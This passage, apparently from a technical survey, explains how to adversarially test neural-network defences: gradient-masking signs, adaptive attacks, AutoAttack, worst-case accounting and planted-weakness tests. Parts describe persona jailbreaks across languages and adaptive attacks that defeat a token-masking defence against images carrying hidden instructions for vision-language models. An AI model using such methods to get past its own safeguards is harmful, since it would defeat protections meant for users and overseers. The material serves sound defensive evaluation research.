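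The direction also differs between languages, with cosine similarity to the English one ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. In a test of one persona jailbreak across nine languages, pushing activations towards the assistant end still reduced harmful assistance from 51.1% to 22.9%. That test added a fixed push to every activation instead of applying a floor. Yoo and colleagues suggest calibrating the cap separately for each language, but did not measure whether the English version worsens ordinary replies in other languages.

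## How to test an activation constraint adversarially

Lu and colleagues never optimised a prompt against their capped models, and Saiyed and colleagues left out the longer attack that mattered most. Such gaps are common, and researchers have been collecting ways to catch them since 2018. The evaluator's job is to try to prove a claim wrong, so they need to know exactly what it is.

### Start with the claim

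You can check a structural claim, such as "at most 64 activations in this layer are non-zero", by proving it from the code and testing a few edge cases (tied values, an all-black image, and the number format of the deployed model). Adversarial attacks add little to these checks.

A behavioural claim needs a threat model and a result that would refute it. The claim "accuracy stays above 50% when an attacker who knows the whole network changes each pixel by at most 8/255" has both. If the designers offer a proof, the evaluator checks that it covers the deployed network, its arithmetic and the right norm. Attackers have to stay within the claim's stated limits. If a paper claims robustness to changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues don't count a longer change as a break, even if the finding is useful.

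A claim about meaning, such as "this unit stands for sarcasm", is hard to test until it predicts something. It might predict which texts activate the unit weakly, or what the model will write if somebody sets the unit to zero.

Sorting claims this way can show that a theorem covers less than it seems to. *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense against images altered to carry hidden instructions, for models that answer questions about pictures. The defense scores each image token, the list of numbers that represents part of the picture, by how strongly it affects the model's internal state at the start of its answer, then sets the top 5% of tokens to zero. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, these scores rank tokens in nearly the same order as the attack's own loss would. The theorem doesn't establish that the model will ignore the hidden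 instruction once those tokens are set to zero, and an attacker who knows the scoring rule can look for images that violate the assumptions.

### Signs that an attack is failing

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. In each, an attack that should be stronger does no better than a weaker one, or an attack fails when it should be certain to succeed.

Two of them appear in the tests of the Hyperprior compression defence by Räber and colleagues. Accuracy on unaltered images was 79.20%, and 400 steps of white-box PGD gave these results:

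| Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.06% |
| 4/255 | 78.92% |
| 8/255 | 79.18% |
| 16/255 | 77.84% |

Accuracy hardly fell as the budget grew eightfold. In a separate ten-step test at 4/255, black-box attackers who didn't know about the defence reduced accuracy to 48.76%, while white-box attackers reduced it only to 78.84%. The white-box attackers could have submitted the same images, so their search had failed. Such warning signs show that an estimate is too high, but not by how much. Even the black-box figure was far above the 0.98% accuracy that remained under BPDA with an imitation network.

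A many-step attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, because it could take the same first step and stop. If it does worse, the search has probably got stuck or is using a bad step size. Plotting the loss after each step helps show which.

The clearest sign that an attack is failing is that the classifier still gets some images right when the attack can change them without limit, because the attacker could replace each image with one from another class. Carlini and colleagues point out that a budget of half the brightness range is enough to turn every image the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than random guessing.

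Random search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, with weights of equal size. Moving every pixel up or down at random typically changes the score 1/√3,072, or about 1/55, as much as following the gradient does. Even the best of 100,000 random tries reaches only about 8% of the gradient's effect. So if random search finds examples that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack is working very badly. Finding nothing with random search is very weak evidence of robustness.

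These signs don't distinguish masking from an ordinary bug or an unfinished search, and their absence doesn't show that a defence is sound. On k-WTA, for example, transfer attacks did worse than white-box PGD, but both greatly overstated its robustness. Räber and colleagues argue that robustness at small budgets is more likely to be genuine if the model fails at large ones. Their results for CRDR, the compression model with realistic detail, show the limits of that argument, because its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell smoothly from 46.08% at 2/255 to 13.86% at 16/255 even though ten steps greatly overstated its robustness.

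### Comparing gradients with finite differences

An evaluator can check a gradient by moving the image a distance η in some direction v, then the same distance the other way, and comparing two estimates of the slope:

v · ∇L(x) and [L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / (2η)

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) ran this check on a defence that puts randomly applied filters in front of a classifier and trains the filters to have gradients that disagree. They tried ten random directions of length 1 per image and three values of η, with the same random filters on both sides of each comparison. The median gap between the two slopes was 0.0056 at η = 0.01, 0.0077 at 0.001 and 0.0048 at 0.0001. They conclude that the gradients are informative and not masked.

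The numbers don't support the conclusion, although testing several distances and fixing the randomness are good practice. The median gradient had a length of 1.67. At the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, an image has 150,528 values, and a random direction typically captures only 1/√150,528, or about 1/388, of the gradient's length. The slope being measured is therefore around 0.004, about the same size as the gap, so a gradient of zero would have done roughly as well.

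The distances are also too short. A move of length 0.01 changes a typical pixel value by about 0.00003, roughly 1/600 of the 4/255 budget. Perfect agreement would show that the software had computed the local slope correctly, but the attack needs a slope that holds over the whole budget. On a flat step of the earlier staircase, the two estimates agree at short distances because both are zero.

The check would be more useful if it reported the gap as a share of the slope, included the direction the attack takes, where the slope is large, and increased η from a tiny value to the full budget. If the estimates agree at small η but diverge as η grows, the gradient is correct but a poor guide for the attack.

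### Searching longer and in other ways

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps until the result stops improving. Räber and colleagues' figures for CRDR at 4/255 show what this looks like:

| PGD steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 36.10% |
| 50 | 23.30% |
| 100 | 20.84% |
| 200 | 19.94% |
| 400 | 19.22% |

The last doubling gained only 0.7 points, so this attack had nearly converged. A different attack might still do much better. For small photographs with a perturbation limit of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million steps. They also suggest using at least ten random starting points and running both attacks aimed at each wrong label and attacks that lower the correct label's score.

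Score-based attacks use the network's output scores but not its gradients, so jumps and flat stretches don't disrupt them the way they disrupt gradient-based attacks. Decision-based attacks use only the final label. They are slower, but rounding or hiding the scores doesn't stop them. Tramèr and colleagues use both kinds to optimise losses that are difficult to differentiate. Randomness can defeat either kind, so an evaluator testing a randomised defence should first fix the random choices and confirm that the attack works, then switch the randomness back on.

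The same code should also attack the same network with the activation constraint removed. If the undefended network survives, the attack is broken.

AutoAttack packages several searches together. Two of its four components are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss based on score differences. In its original form, the second loss is

−(z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

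where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves this loss unchanged, so extreme confidence doesn't flatten it as it flattens cross-entropy. (The formula needs at least three labels, so it wouldn't have helped with the ballots.) The third component, FAB, searches for the nearest point where the label changes. Guesmi and Shafique describe it as gradient-free, but it uses gradients. Only Square Attack, the fourth, does without them.

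AutoAttack isn't tailored to any particular defence, so it is a good baseline but not an adaptive attack. Its component attacks can also give very different results. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) tested a defence that had kept 32.32% accuracy under the PGD attack originally used to evaluate it. AutoAttack's version of PGD reduced accuracy to 8.16%, and FAB, another AutoAttack component, reduced it to 0.71%.

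### The worst case for each input

An attacker needs only one method to work on a given image, and it can be a different method for the next image. The evaluator should therefore count an image as robust only if it survives every attack:

average over images of [ minimum over attacks of "still correct" ]

Many papers instead report the accuracy left by the single best attack, which can be much higher. Suppose three attacks on 100 images leave accuracies of 60%, 55% and 58%. These invented numbers show one way that could happen:

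| Attacks that leave the image correctly classified | Images |
|---|---|
| All three | 31 |
| First and second only | 8 |
| First and third only | 12 |
| Second and third only | 9 |
| First only | 9 |
| Second only | 7 |
| Third only | 6 |
| None | 18 |

The strongest single attack reduces accuracy to 55%, but the model classifies only 31 of the 100 images correctly under all three attacks, so robust accuracy is at most 31%. The three average accuracies alone are consistent with a worst-case accuracy anywhere from 0% to 55%, so the evaluator has to keep the result for each image.

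Guesmi and Shafique ran several adaptive attacks on a ResNet at 4/255. PGD with EOT left 53.78% accuracy, and AutoAttack with EOT left 50.12%. Adding BPDA made both attacks weaker, leaving 60.19% and 58.73%. The filters were already differentiable, so BPDA probably replaced a useful gradient with a worse one. Guesmi and Shafique nevertheless highlight the BPDA results in the text. Accuracy against the strongest of these attacks for each image can't be above 50.12%, and it may be well below.

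(Random defences need one precaution. If a network misclassifies an unaltered image in 5% of runs, at least one of 20 attempts will "succeed" 64% of the time by chance. Each successful image therefore needs a retest on fresh random draws.)

### When an adaptive attack fails

Zhang and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on their token-masking defence. The first penalises high scores, so that the hidden instruction spreads over more tokens. The second applies the mask at every step and optimises what gets through. The third replaces the sharp top-5% cutoff with a smooth one so that gradients can pass through the choice of tokens. These are the success rates for jailbreak images:

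| Attack | Budget 32/256 | Budget 64/256 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no defence | 82.73% | 68.18% |
| Ordinary, with defence | 0.91% | 0.00% |
| Penalty on high scores | 4.55% | 26.36% |
| Mask applied at every step | 19.09% | 31.82% |

The near-zero rates evidently depend on the attacker not knowing about the defence. At the larger budget, trying both adaptive attacks on each prompt would succeed on between 31.82% and 58.18% of prompts, depending on how much the two attacks' successes overlap.

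The third attack made no meaningful progress in 10,000 steps, so its failure provides almost no evidence about whether successful images exist. Zhang and colleagues report unstable optimisation and suggest that the gradient of the smooth mask conflicts with that of the attack. That may be correct, but the instability could also arise because the token scores are themselves the sizes of gradients. Passing gradients through the mask therefore means differentiating a gradient, which can be very noisy.

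One follow-up experiment could start the attack from the images that the second attack found, some of which already work. Another could mask very few tokens at first and gradually increase the share to 5%. A third could use BPDA, with the smooth cutoff in the backward pass only. If all three also stalled, the failure would begin to count as evidence for the defence.

In the first row of the table, doubling the budget lowered the success rate on the undefended model by 14.55 points, even though the attacker could have reused the image made for the smaller budget. The basic attack needed more work before anyone adapted it, so the other figures at 64/256 are probably too low as well.

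### Planting a weakness

Zimmermann and colleagues propose a direct way to tell a strong defence from a weak attack. They build a vulnerable copy of the defended network, with an adversarial example that they know is there, and check whether the attack finds it. The procedure for one test image is:

1. Draw many random points inside the budget, usually 999, and usually one point at a corner of it.
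2. Run them all through the defended network, stopping before the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to give the corner point one label and all the other points, including the original image, another.
4. If the new layer separates them perfectly, run the original attack on the new network with its original settings. Otherwise, skip the image.

The corner point is now a guaranteed adversarial example. Every layer before the last is unchanged, so an activation constraint that disrupts gradients still disrupts them. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

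The evaluator also tries a few hundred random points on each image. If these points succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative. Adding more inner points or moving the new decision boundary closer to the corner point makes the test harder.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed, including the one for k-WTA. In the evaluation of a 2021 defence by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The code let some layers keep updating their statistics, so the network changed during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised the test score to 100%. On the real defence, accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

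A defence that monitors activations for signs of attack needs two versions of the test. The planted example is an image that the monitor accepts in the first version and one that it rejects in the second. An attack that ignores the monitor may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack on one such monitor scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack that accounted for the monitor scored 99% and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

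Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed images away from the network's predicted label rather than the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this bug because the planted network makes no mistakes on unaltered images. In the other, random points succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Four improved attacks failed the test but still broke the real defences, so failing it doesn't make an attack useless.

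All thirteen defences were eventually broken, so these experiments don't show what result the test would give for a careful evaluation of a robust network. Still, the test catches a kind of error that people otherwise find only when somebody builds a better attack.

### Testing readability and control

Claims about meaning can be tested the same way, by searching for cases where a unit's label is wrong. Weak activations are a good place to start, because SoLU's neurons looked much cleaner at their strongest activations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit labelled "legal language" activates on 1,000 tokens. Its activation averages 4.0 on 50 tokens, all from legal texts, and 0.3 on the other 950, which come from all sorts of texts. The strong activations add up to 200 and the weak ones to 285, so most of the unit's total activation has nothing to do with law. The evaluator should sample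 examples across the whole range of activation values and judge them without knowing which model they came from.

The next comparison is with a copy of the network with random weights, because automated descriptions of random language models scored about as well as those of trained ones. Only the difference between the trained and random networks' results can reflect anything the model learned.

To find out what else a concept value carries, the evaluator can train a separate predictor to recover facts from it that it isn't supposed to contain. To test the leakage measure itself, an engineer can hide a known yes-or-no fact in the value's decimals and check that the measure detects it. If it doesn't, a low leakage score is little evidence that the real model doesn't leak.

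Before testing a claim about control, the evaluator should predict in writing what the intervention will change and what it will leave unchanged. A random change of the same size is a good comparison. If people will correct several values in practice, the evaluator should also test correcting only some of them, in different orders.

A constraint can also work for reasons its designers didn't intend. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, studied defences against attackers who reconstruct training photographs of faces from a trained model. One defence, BiDO, penalises statistical dependence between the images and the network's activations. It reduced the share of reconstructions that a separate network recognised as the right person from 88.2% to 78.0%, even though dependence rose slightly. When Torp and colleagues changed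 the penalty's strength so that dependence fell sharply in three of the four measured layers, the share rose to 81.5%.

This suggests testing whether any constraint changes the quantity it targets, and whether that change produces the promised benefit. Side effects also need testing, since defences of this type that gave better privacy tended to be more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

Finally, the evaluator should train the model further and repeat the tests, because training may change what a unit means even though a rule built into the architecture stays in place. The fairest way to do this is to score the old descriptions of the units on the updated model, since writing new ones would hide any change in meaning.

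### When to stop

Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some completely ineffective defences to satisfy every item, and they note that Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known, does not satisfy them all. An attacker can always try something new, so no list of tests can show that every attack will fail.

That objection is right about certainty, but the checks have a more modest purpose. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A reader who finds an error in a proof can reject the proof without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, a reviewer who finds that an attack misses a planted example can reject a robustness figure without breaking the defence.

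It is reasonable to stop testing when doubling the effort no longer changes the result, unrelated attacks agree, the attack finds planted weaknesses, and the team has no untested ideas for getting around the constraint. An honest report then gives the result as "at most 31%, under these attacks", lists every setting, and comes with the code and weights. Releasing these can save other testers a lot of work, since Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as testing them. If a decision depends on the estimate not falling later, it needs a certificate instead.
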